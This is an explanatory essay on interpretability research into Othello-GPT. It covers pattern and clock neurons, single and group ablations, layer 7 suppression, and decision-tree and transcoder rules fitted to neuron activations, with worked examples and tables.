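In layers 4 to 6, the single-move neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 cover 75.2% of all patterns, or about 779. When Lin and colleagues included all neurons with an F1 score above 0.9, the share rose to 90.6%.

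A neuron can have a high F1 score for a group of patterns and still miss the rarest ones. In the rough model where squares are independent, 60,000 positions contain about 1,875 cases of a given three-square line and 29 of a given six-square line. A neuron that fires on every case of the short line and nowhere else has a recall of 0.985 for the two lines together and an F1 score of 0.992. Recall therefore needs to be measured separately for each pattern, though even 60,000 positions contain only a few cases of the longest lines.

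L5N1393 would probably fail this test as a detector of its diagonal line. Its spectrum plot showed many positions where the line was present but the activation was negative, so its recall is too low.

### Removing one neuron at a time

For each pattern neuron, the researchers collected games containing at least one of its patterns. They ablated the neuron and measured the change in the probability of its move and of every other token. Layers 0 to 2 had no significant number of pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of the other squares by 0.03%. In layer 7, ablation raised the probability of the neuron's move by 15% on average.

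These figures appear to be percentage points. Probabilities add up to 100%, so if one move loses 1.5 points, the other 60 tokens gain 0.025 points each on average, which rounds to the reported 0.03.

A change in probability can be converted into a change in the move's logit. If only that logit changes, and the probability goes from p to p′, then

Δ = ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

For a legal move that starts at 14%, the two averages give:

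| Layers | Probability after ablation | Implied change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 12.5% | −0.13 |
| 7 | 29% | +0.92 |

By this rough measure, a layer 7 pattern neuron lowers its move about seven times as strongly as an earlier one raises it. This may be partly because later layers can compensate for a missing neuron in layer 5, while layer 7 has no later layer to compensate for one missing there.

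Through their output weights, almost all the layer 7 pattern neurons have a strongly negative direct attribution, below −0.8, to the logit of the move that their patterns make legal.

### Why would the network lower a legal move?

Lin and colleagues suggest that the suppression comes from the training objective. The best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so a score that is too high is an error even if the move is legal.

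A move's logit could become too high when several lines make the move legal. In the rough model, more than one line does so in about 15% of the positions where C0 is legal, and in nearly a quarter of those where C2 is. Suppose each line adds 3 to the move's logit. A move with two lines then has a logit 3 higher than a move with one, so it is about 20 times as probable, although the two should be equally likely. If a neuron in the last layer subtracted half of each move's logit, the gap would shrink to 1.5 and the ratio to about 4.5.

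A researcher could test this version of the explanation by looking at the positions that activate the suppressing neurons most strongly. If these neurons respond to the size of the score, those positions should be ones where several lines make the move legal at once. If the neurons fire equally strongly whether one line or three make the move legal, they lower the score of every legal move by the same amount, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

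Other observations suggest that layer 7 makes corrections. Singh and colleagues left it out when they replaced neurons with simple rules, because it seemed to do a final clean-up of the output and simple rules described it poorly. In Nanda's patching experiment, a layer 7 neuron strongly lowered the logit of C0 even in the corrupted run, where C0 was illegal, so it was not acting purely as a detector of legal patterns.

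### Identical boards, opposite effects

Take two invented neurons that both fire with an activation of 3 whenever C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. One is in layer 5 and the other in layer 7:

| | Neuron P (layer 5) | Neuron Q (layer 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation when the line is present | 3 | 3 |
| w_out · u_C0 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Direct effect on the logit of C0 | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The two neurons have the same strongest positions, average boards, precision, recall and spectrum plots, because all of these depend only on the activations and the boards, not on the output weights. A researcher who looked only at the boards would probably describe both neurons as "C0 is legal" and assume that both raise C0, which would be wrong for Q.

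Direct logit attribution would correct the mistake by showing that the effects have opposite signs, but looking at more games would not. The method works especially well in layer 7, where a neuron can affect the logits only through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

Neurons that help to work out the board can differ in the same way. Singh and colleagues used F1 to rank neurons by how well their firing matched the event "the last move flipped G2". Two of the top four recorded that G2 is "theirs", as one might expect when the opponent has just flipped the disc, but the other two had different functions related to G2. Ranking by F1 favours neurons that fire only on the event, regardless of what they write to the residual stream.

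### What L1N421 reads and writes

L1N421 fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are filled. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* also examines the neuron's output weights, which push the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The neuron's activation doesn't need to depend on whether D4 is filled, because D4 is one of the four central squares, which are never blank. If a move to A4 flips both B4 and C4, D4 also ends up as theirs, because it either flips with them or holds the disc that closes the line.

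The case study measured the neuron's contribution at one move of one game. Before layer 1, the network gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probabilities for C4, and after it, the network correctly favoured "theirs". L1N421 supplied about 37% of this change. About 60% of its activation could be traced to the move to A4, so the effect of that move through L1N421 explains roughly 22% of the change. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30% of the MLP's contribution. Both fire rarely and also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs", so in this case neurons with related functions push in the same direction.

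The inputs to L1N421 show how it avoids firing when B4 is blank. The table compares the game above with one where a player moved to A4 while B4 was still empty. Each number is a contribution to the dot product with the neuron's input weights:

| Source | B4 and C4 filled | B4 blank |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before layer 0, which encodes the latest move | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
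| MLP in layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention in layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total before the bias | 3.54 | 0.47 |

The neuron fires in the first game but not in the second, so its bias must lie between about −3.5 and −0.5. The MLP's contribution changes sign because of L0N377, the neuron that inhibits L1N421. By default, L0N377 fires when a player moves to A4. But if someone has already played B4, three attention heads carry a strong negative signal from that move and keep L0N377 inactive.

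L1N421 has no such check on who owns the discs. In the seven games where it fires even though C4 is "mine", it still pushes C4 towards "theirs". The case study tracked the probe's reading of C4 through the layers, counting a state as settled once the probe gave it a probability above 80%. The reading settled on "mine" after layer 1 in one game, after layer 3 in four and after layer 4 in two.

In the game where C4 was settled after layer 1, other components must have outweighed L1N421's incorrect contribution almost immediately. In all seven games, the representation was correct before the MLP in layer 5, where many pattern neurons read the board, so L1N421's errors don't necessarily lead to wrong moves. The case study doesn't identify the components that correct these errors.

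A rule that is sometimes wrong may still be useful at this stage. By layer 1, the network can distinguish filled squares from blank ones quite well, but it needs several more layers to determine who owns each disc. As a reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explains, the network cannot simply update the previous board because it builds the boards for all moves in parallel. If a board is complete only after layer 4, no earlier layer can use it to compute the next one. Another reader compared the network to fast parallel circuits, which often perform redundant steps or start down false branches that other parts must suppress.

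### What would L1N421's strongest positions have suggested?

L1N421 fires after a move to A4 in 44 positions, and B4 and C4 are both theirs in 37 of them. If ownership doesn't affect how strongly the neuron fires, there is a 14% chance that B4 and C4 would both be theirs in all ten of the strongest of these positions. The obvious description would then be "A4, B4 and C4 are theirs".

With 30 positions, about five would be exceptions, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 10,000. A researcher would know that the ownership condition sometimes fails, but might dismiss the exceptions as noise. Comparing the neuron's activations on the 37 boards with its activations on the other seven would show whether ownership matters.

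The neuron detects whether B4 and C4 are filled and, if they are, adds evidence that they are theirs. Treating "B4 and C4 are theirs" as information the neuron receives would be the more serious mistake. The boards that activate it most strongly show the true state of each square, which in most of these games matches what the neuron's output indicates. These boards therefore can't show whether the neuron receives that information or infers it from other clues.

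D4 could mislead a reader in a similar way. It is usually theirs when B4 and C4 are, so it would stand out on the average board, and the reader might add it to the firing condition. Under the proposed rule, however, the neuron fires regardless of who owns D4, and D4 is only part of the neuron's effect.

Lin and colleagues conjecture that the network works out the whole board by adding up many rules of this kind. They also found that L1N421's rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, so the network would need a separate rule for each place. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports a failed attempt to explain flips through single neurons and describes the failure as possible mild evidence against the conjecture. Understanding one neuron well isn't enough to settle the question, especially as the path from A4 through L1N421 explained only about a fifth of the change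 it was meant to explain.

### Neurons that follow the move number

Some neurons respond more to how far the game has progressed than to which moves the players made. Lin and colleagues call them clock neurons and give L0N18 as an example. They found evidence that these neurons read the positional encoding, the part of the network's input that marks each move's place in the sequence.

The move number helps predict legal moves even without knowledge of the board. A disc has to go next to an existing one, so a corner can't be legal in the first five moves. In random games, corners and edges usually become legal much later. A network could therefore lower the scores of these squares early and raise them later, except perhaps in the last few moves, when almost all squares are filled.

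Average boards are a poor guide to such neurons, because late boards are full anyway. A better test is to calculate how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the move number explains:

S = Var(ā_n) / Var(a)

Here ā_n is the neuron's average activation at move n over many games, and Var(a) is the variance of all its activations. If a neuron has the same activation at a given move in every game, S is 1. If it fires exactly when one particular three-square line is present, S is about 0.008 in the rough model. The line is somewhat more common late in the game, but most positions at any move number don't contain it.

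Matching the boards by move number gives a second check. For a pure clock neuron, the matched averages should be close to zero on every square. If a neuron also depends on a certain line, the averages would still show that line.

Neither check shows what effect a neuron has. Two neurons that fire in the last 15 moves would have the same late boards as their maximum-activating examples even if one raised the scores of corners and the other lowered the scores of squares that are usually filled by then. Lin's team think clock neurons adjust the scores of moves to suit the phase of the game, but leave open how the network uses them.

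### Dropout and small ablation effects

Removing a typical pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowers the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points. The neuron may be unimportant, or other neurons may compensate for its removal. Compensation is plausible because Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which discourages it from relying on any single part.

*Superposition and Dropout* found that dropout increased the number of dimensions used for each feature in toy networks. Removing one dimension then removes a smaller part of the feature.

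Othello-GPT seems to store some facts twice. The stream before layer 0 already encodes the latest move, yet the move-detecting neurons in layer 0 encode it again. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* suggests that the network may do this because it has spare capacity. In the game where L1N421 fires, the two sources contribute about equally to its input (1.00 from the stream before layer 0 and 1.12 from the layer 0 MLP). Removing the MLP's whole contribution would lower the total from 3.54 to 2.42, which might still be enough to make L1N421 fire.

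A rough calculation shows that the single ablations explain little of a legal move's score. The log-probabilities of legal and illegal moves differ by about 9, but removing one pattern neuron lowers the logit by only about 0.13. If each square had ten such neurons and their effects added up, removing all ten would lower the logit by about 1.3. Either these neurons have a larger effect together than the single ablations suggest, or most of the score comes from other parts of the network.

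Ablating neurons as a group has a larger effect. Singh and colleagues used decision trees to select all the neurons that respond to a given three-square line, then set them to zero together. The logit of the move fell by 1.61 on average, which is about 12 times the estimate for a single neuron but still far less than 9. They conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

Three invented pairs of neurons show why single ablations are ambiguous. The numbers are changes in the logit of C0:

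| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute independently | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Either one is enough for the full score | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Neither affects C0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column distinguishes two neurons that back each other up from two irrelevant neurons. If there are ten neurons for one move, there are 1,023 possible groups to remove, and the backup might also be an attention head or a neuron that normally does something else.

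If the suppressing neurons in layer 7 subtract half of a move's score, removing a layer 5 neuron that contributes 2 to that score lowers the final logit by only 1, because the suppressing neurons then subtract 1 less. This would happen even if no other neuron took over the removed neuron's function.

The choice of measure matters too. For small changes, the change in probability is approximately

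Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δ

With K legal moves, p is about 1/K. The same fall of 0.13 in the logit lowers p by about 3.3 percentage points when there are two legal moves, but by only 0.6 when there are 20. The average change in p over many positions therefore depends partly on how many legal moves those positions have.

An ablation can have a large effect without changing the number of wrong moves. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, which reduces the odds of D1 by a factor of about 90 if the other logits stay the same. But the illegal moves had logits of about 2.19, so D1 still ranked above them and the prediction counted as correct.

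Dropout may not be the only cause of redundancy. Language models can have backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when a researcher removes others. One commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* attributes these heads to dropout. But GPT-Neo seems to have some too, and the commenter recalls that it was trained without dropout.

Nanda recommended retraining Othello-GPT without dropout, which would show how much of its redundancy comes from dropout. But the new network would have different neurons, so it could not show whether a particular neuron in the existing network has backups. To test for backups, a researcher could remove the pattern neurons for one move one at a time, without restoring any. If the first few removals have little effect and later ones have much more, the remaining neurons were probably compensating for those already removed.

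## Does a rule fitted to all positions describe a neuron better?

Researchers have to find all the neurons that respond to one line before they can remove them. Studying 16,384 neurons one by one through the positions that activate them most strongly would take a long time and miss conditions that only show up in weaker activations. Singh and colleagues instead wrote a program that fits a short rule to each neuron's activations in all positions, including the many where the neuron is inactive.

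Research on image networks gives reasons to use a neuron's whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes neurons with logical formulas and reports that the best formula changes with the range of activations it has to match.

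### From activations to a rule

Singh and colleagues use decision trees. A decision tree sorts positions by a series of yes/no questions, such as "Is D1 theirs?", and makes a prediction at the end of each path. For each neuron, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on 6,000 games, or about 354,000 positions, and record the neuron's activations.
2. Describe every position by 320 yes/no features. For each of the 64 squares, these record whether it is mine, theirs or blank, whether the last player moved there, and whether that move flipped its disc.
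3. Choose the question that makes the activations within the two resulting groups as similar as possible. Repeat this within each group, up to a depth of four questions.
4. At the end of each path, predict the average activation of the positions that reach it.

Suppose an invented neuron has an activation of 3 when C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, and 0 otherwise. In the rough model where squares are independent, the tree first asks about D1 or E2, because those conditions hold less often than "C0 blank" and so narrow the search more. One path then looks like this:

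| Answers so far | Share of positions | Average activation | R² if the tree stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 0.09 | 0 |
| D1 theirs | 1 in 4 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| D1 theirs, E2 mine | 1 in 16 | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| D1 theirs, E2 mine, C0 blank | 1 in 32 | 3.00 | 1 |

Every other path ends with a prediction of 0. The last column gives R², a measure of fit explained below.

To turn a tree into a rule, the program divides the ends of its paths into "on" and "off". It places the threshold so that the activations within each group vary as little as possible (Otsu's method). The conditions along a path that ends in "on" form an AND, and the whole rule is an OR of these ANDs. If the invented neuron also responded to the line along row C, its rule would be:

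(C0 blank AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine) OR (C0 blank AND C1 theirs AND C2 mine)

The program also simplifies the conditions. For example, if a path establishes that E2 is neither theirs nor blank, the rule becomes "E2 mine".

A researcher can then enter a pattern and get a list of the neurons whose rules it satisfies. Singh and colleagues give the example "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", the line that Nanda found for L5N1393. However, their paper doesn't name L5N1393 or print its tree, so it doesn't explain why the neuron is often inactive when the line is present, a question the spectrum plot left open. A tree with four questions has room for one more condition after these three. If the missing condition concerns a single square, the last move or a flip, the tree could include it. Otherwise, the path for the line would end in a mixture of high and low activations. Singh and colleagues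 have released their trees, so this is easy to check.

### What R² measures

R² is the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ (a_i − â_i)² / Σ (a_i − ā)²

Here a_i is the activation in position i, â_i is the tree's prediction, and ā is the average activation over all positions. R² is 1 for a perfect tree and 0 for a tree that always predicts the average. A bad tree can score below 0 on new games.

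R² is lower for rules that are too broad. For the invented neuron, the rule "D1 theirs and E2 mine" has an R² of 0.48 and "C0 is legal" has an R² of about 0.16, although both rules fit all of the neuron's strongest positions.

R² also falls when a rule leaves out a condition. Neuron B from the earlier comparison fires on only 40 of the 120 positions with the line, so the line alone gives an R² of 0.32. Neuron C fires strongly on the line and weakly elsewhere. Its R² is 0.98, although its precision was only 0.30, because R² squares the errors and so gives little weight to weak firings.

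### How many neurons follow a short rule?

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) have an R² above 0.7. Layers 5 and 6, which turn the board into legal moves, contain the most such neurons. The 0.7 cut-off is fairly lenient, since it allows rules that leave up to 30% of the variation unexplained.

Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two simpler methods. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few features. RIPPER, an older program for learning rules, predicts only whether the neuron is on. Singh and colleagues counted a neuron as on when its activation was above 10% of its maximum. The trees did better than lasso on R² and better than RIPPER on F1.

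A weighted sum does badly because it can't express an AND. In the rough model, the best weighted sum explains only 23% of the variation in the invented neuron, because it has to predict some activation whenever one or two of the conditions hold. In a real neuron, the bias and GELU prevent this problem.

The trees also matched the neurons' input weights better than the other methods did. For each neuron, the researchers listed the board features whose probe directions stood out in the input weights, then counted how many of those features each method had also found. Nanda made a similar comparison for one neuron, L5N1393. Trees that used the probe's readings performed about as well as trees that used the true board, so errors in the network's picture of the board don't seem to limit the trees much.

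To test whether the rules capture what the network uses, Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of all neurons above the 0.7 cut-off with their trees' predictions. They did this for whole layers at a time, leaving out layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

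The comparison with the average is more informative because both replacements keep a neuron's typical activation, but only the tree lets it vary with the board. The network therefore uses this variation, and the trees reproduce enough of it for the network to use. The test doesn't show that the network could run on rules alone, because the neurons without a good tree, more than half of layer 5, kept their true activations.

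### Removing the neurons for one line

A good fit doesn't show whether the neurons that respond to a line help the network predict the move that line makes legal. Singh and colleagues tested this for each of the 60 playable squares, and the group removal described earlier was part of that test. For each square, they chose two lines of three squares that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly picked one as the target. They then set the neurons for the target line to zero.

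For C0, the target line might be the diagonal through D1 and E2, and the comparison line the one through C1 and C2. From 500 test games, the researchers collected a set of positions with the target line but not the comparison line, and a second set with the reverse. C0 is legal in both sets, so the network should predict it in both.

If the neurons detect that C0 is legal, they fire in both sets, and setting them to zero should lower the model's output for C0 equally in both. If they detect only the diagonal, they are inactive in the second set, and setting them to zero should change almost nothing there.

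The table shows the average effect on the move. The last two columns leave out the 12 squares next to the four central ones:

| Effect of removing the neurons | Target line, 60 squares | Comparison line, 60 squares | Target line, 48 squares | Comparison line, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
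| Cases below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 5% of original probability | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Cases below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons matter more when their own line is present, by every measure but by different amounts, so they don't simply detect that the move is legal. Outside the middle 4×4 squares, the move falls below 1% of its original probability ten times as often with the target line as without it, but its logit falls only 2.7 times as much. The tenfold ratio comes from extreme cases, since a move that starts at 14% has to lose about 4.8 from its logit to fall that far. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 inner squares only after seeing poor results there, which they attribute to more shared behaviour among those squares. With all 60 squares, the tenfold ratio drops to about four.

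With the comparison line, the logit fell by 0.68 even outside the centre, though it should hardly have changed if all of the removed neurons detected only the target line. One likely reason is the way the program selects neurons. A neuron whose rule is an OR of several lines for C0 satisfies the query for the diagonal, and so does one whose rule is just "C0 blank and D1 theirs". Some of the removed neurons may therefore respond to the comparison line too. Removing neurons can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the line. A researcher could estimate this effect by removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not involve the square.

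The effect on the target line is also incomplete. Even outside the centre, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. The network may also predict these moves using attention heads and neurons whose rules are too long for the trees to represent. In some positions, a third line also makes the move legal.

A second copy of the board is a less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 5, where it was 99.4% accurate. They then removed the probe's directions from the stream and trained a new probe, which did no better than chance. If the network had stored a second copy in linear form, the new probe should have done better than chance.

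The neurons were removed together, so the test does not show what each one contributes. L5N1393 could belong to the group for its line and still have little effect on C0.

### Good rules, different effects

The trees predict only a neuron's activations, not what it writes to the residual stream. The strongest positions have the same limit, as the G2 example showed. Of the four neurons that best matched a flip of G2 by F1, only two wrote "G2 is theirs". Singh and colleagues compared this F1 ranking with a ranking by how strongly each neuron writes "G2 is theirs" when the flip occurs.

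A neuron that fires on many events would have a low F1 for this event but could still be important for recording it. Finding the neurons that update G2 therefore requires the ranking by what neurons write. The ranking by F1 is the one to use for finding neurons with a simple firing condition.

### Neurons that no short rule fits

The other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 have an R² of 0.7 or less. Some of them may still follow exact rules that are too long for a tree with four questions.

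Suppose a neuron fires on exactly one line of five squares. The tree can check only four of them and will probably omit the check for a blank square, which is the least informative. In the rough model, half of the positions that pass the four checks lack the full line, so R² is about 0.5. The neuron would count as having no good rule, although its behaviour is perfectly regular.

A tree needs more paths to describe a neuron that responds to several lines. If the neuron responds to two lines of three squares for the same move, a tree can still reach an R² of about 0.92. But C0 has 16 lines, and a tree of this depth has at most 16 paths, some of which must cover the positions where the neuron is inactive. So some of the neurons that *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* identifies as near-perfect detectors of a group of lines may fail the 0.7 test.

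Deeper trees would capture more of these rules but would be harder to read. They still could not use information missing from the 320 features, such as the move number. A tree can therefore describe a clock neuron only indirectly, through the squares that are usually filled by a certain point in the game.

Other parts of the computation may not follow rules about single neurons. The clearest negative result is Jim Maar's 2025 attempt to explain flipped discs. Each of his rules specified an opposing disc, a direction, and the number of discs to flip before reaching it. For example, if the opponent has just played F5 and already has a disc on C2, the two discs between them on the diagonal, E4 and D3, must flip.

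Maar counted a neuron as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. Maar then kept only the neurons for the applicable rules and set all others to their average activations. The network did no better at flipping discs than when every neuron was set to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as following a rule that Maar set few of them to their averages.

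L1N1411 was one of the convincing examples behind the attempt. Its weights suggested that it detects flips along the diagonal towards C2, and the removal test worked in the case Maar had studied. But a difference in averages is a weak criterion, because a neuron can pass it while responding mainly to something else. Maar also tested only one example thoroughly and could not rule out a bug.

The result is compatible with Singh and colleagues' replacement test, because Maar removed the unexplained neurons, while Singh and colleagues left them running. Maar also found that attention heads seem to copy the colours of discs from earlier moves. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover this mechanism, because it is spread over many moves and does not consist of rules in single neurons.

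### Fitting rules to learned features

Superposition could also explain a poor fit, because no short rule can describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated features. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore tried to separate the features before fitting trees. Zhang trained a smaller, six-layer network on random games on a 6×6 board, then replaced each of its MLPs with a transcoder. A transcoder is a much wider substitute, here with 8,192 features, only a few of which are usually active at once. With a transcoder, the network still predicted legal moves almost as accurately as before.

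Zhang fitted a tree to each feature, using about 700 yes/no descriptions of the position and the game so far. These included which squares players had already used and how many legal moves there were. The trees could ask up to ten questions. The table shows how many features they described well:

| Layer | Features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
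| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

At the stricter cut-off, the share falls from layer to layer. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream showed the same trend, falling from 35.8% in layer 0 to 6.8% in layer 5. Zhang's explanation is that early layers record simple facts, such as whether a player has used a certain square, while later layers have to check several directions at once to find legal moves.

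This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6. Part of the difference comes from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.90, the share falls until layer 3 and then rises again. Many features in the last layer therefore have fairly good rules, but few have near-perfect ones. Zhang notes that most of these rules come from deep trees that people can't easily understand.

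Layer 5 is the last layer of Zhang's network and produces its output, so it corresponds more closely to layer 7 of Othello-GPT than to layer 5. Simple rules also described layer 7 poorly. The boards, the features available to the trees and the units also differ, so the two trends can't be compared layer by layer.

Zhang argues that superposition limits trees fitted to ordinary neurons to an R² of about 0.8, and that separating the features removes this limit. The comparison does not establish this, because R² and F1 measure different things. F1 depends only on whether a unit is on, while R² also depends on how strongly it fires. Suppose a neuron with no superposition fires on exactly one three-square line, and its activations when it fires average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The line predicts perfectly whether the neuron fires, so F1 is 1, but R² is only about 0.8.

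Zhang's sampling may also have raised the scores. Zhang trained the trees on roughly equal numbers of active and inactive positions. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of positions, and its rule identifies all of them but also wrongly predicts activity in 1% of the others. In a balanced sample, F1 is 0.995. In ordinary games, about half of the positions the rule predicts to be active are inactive, and F1 is 0.67. If Zhang also used balanced samples to validate the trees, some of the near-perfect rules would do much worse across all positions.

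To find out why some features are hard to explain, Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine 100 trees. For 70.9% of the transcoder features, both methods had an F1 above 0.9. For 13.3%, only the forest did, which suggests that the rule was too complex for one tree. For 13.1%, neither did, which suggests that the 700 descriptions lacked something the feature responds to. The two problems were about equally common for the transcoders, although Zhang considers missing descriptions the main one. For the sparse autoencoders, missing descriptions were clearly more common, at 20.0% against 7.7%.

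Zhang also changed individual features during a game to test whether they affect the predicted moves. In layer 0, one feature indicated that the last move was on square 32 and another that it was on square 18. When Zhang swapped their activations, the probability of a move that would be legal only after a move on square 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All of these experiments used a single game, so they show that such features can affect predictions but not how often they do.

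In the same game, one layer 1 feature had a rule that predicted almost perfectly when the feature would be active, with an F1 of 0.991. When Zhang set the feature to zero at move 3, the total probability of legal moves rose from 75.1% to 91.4%, so its activity had made the network's prediction worse in this position.
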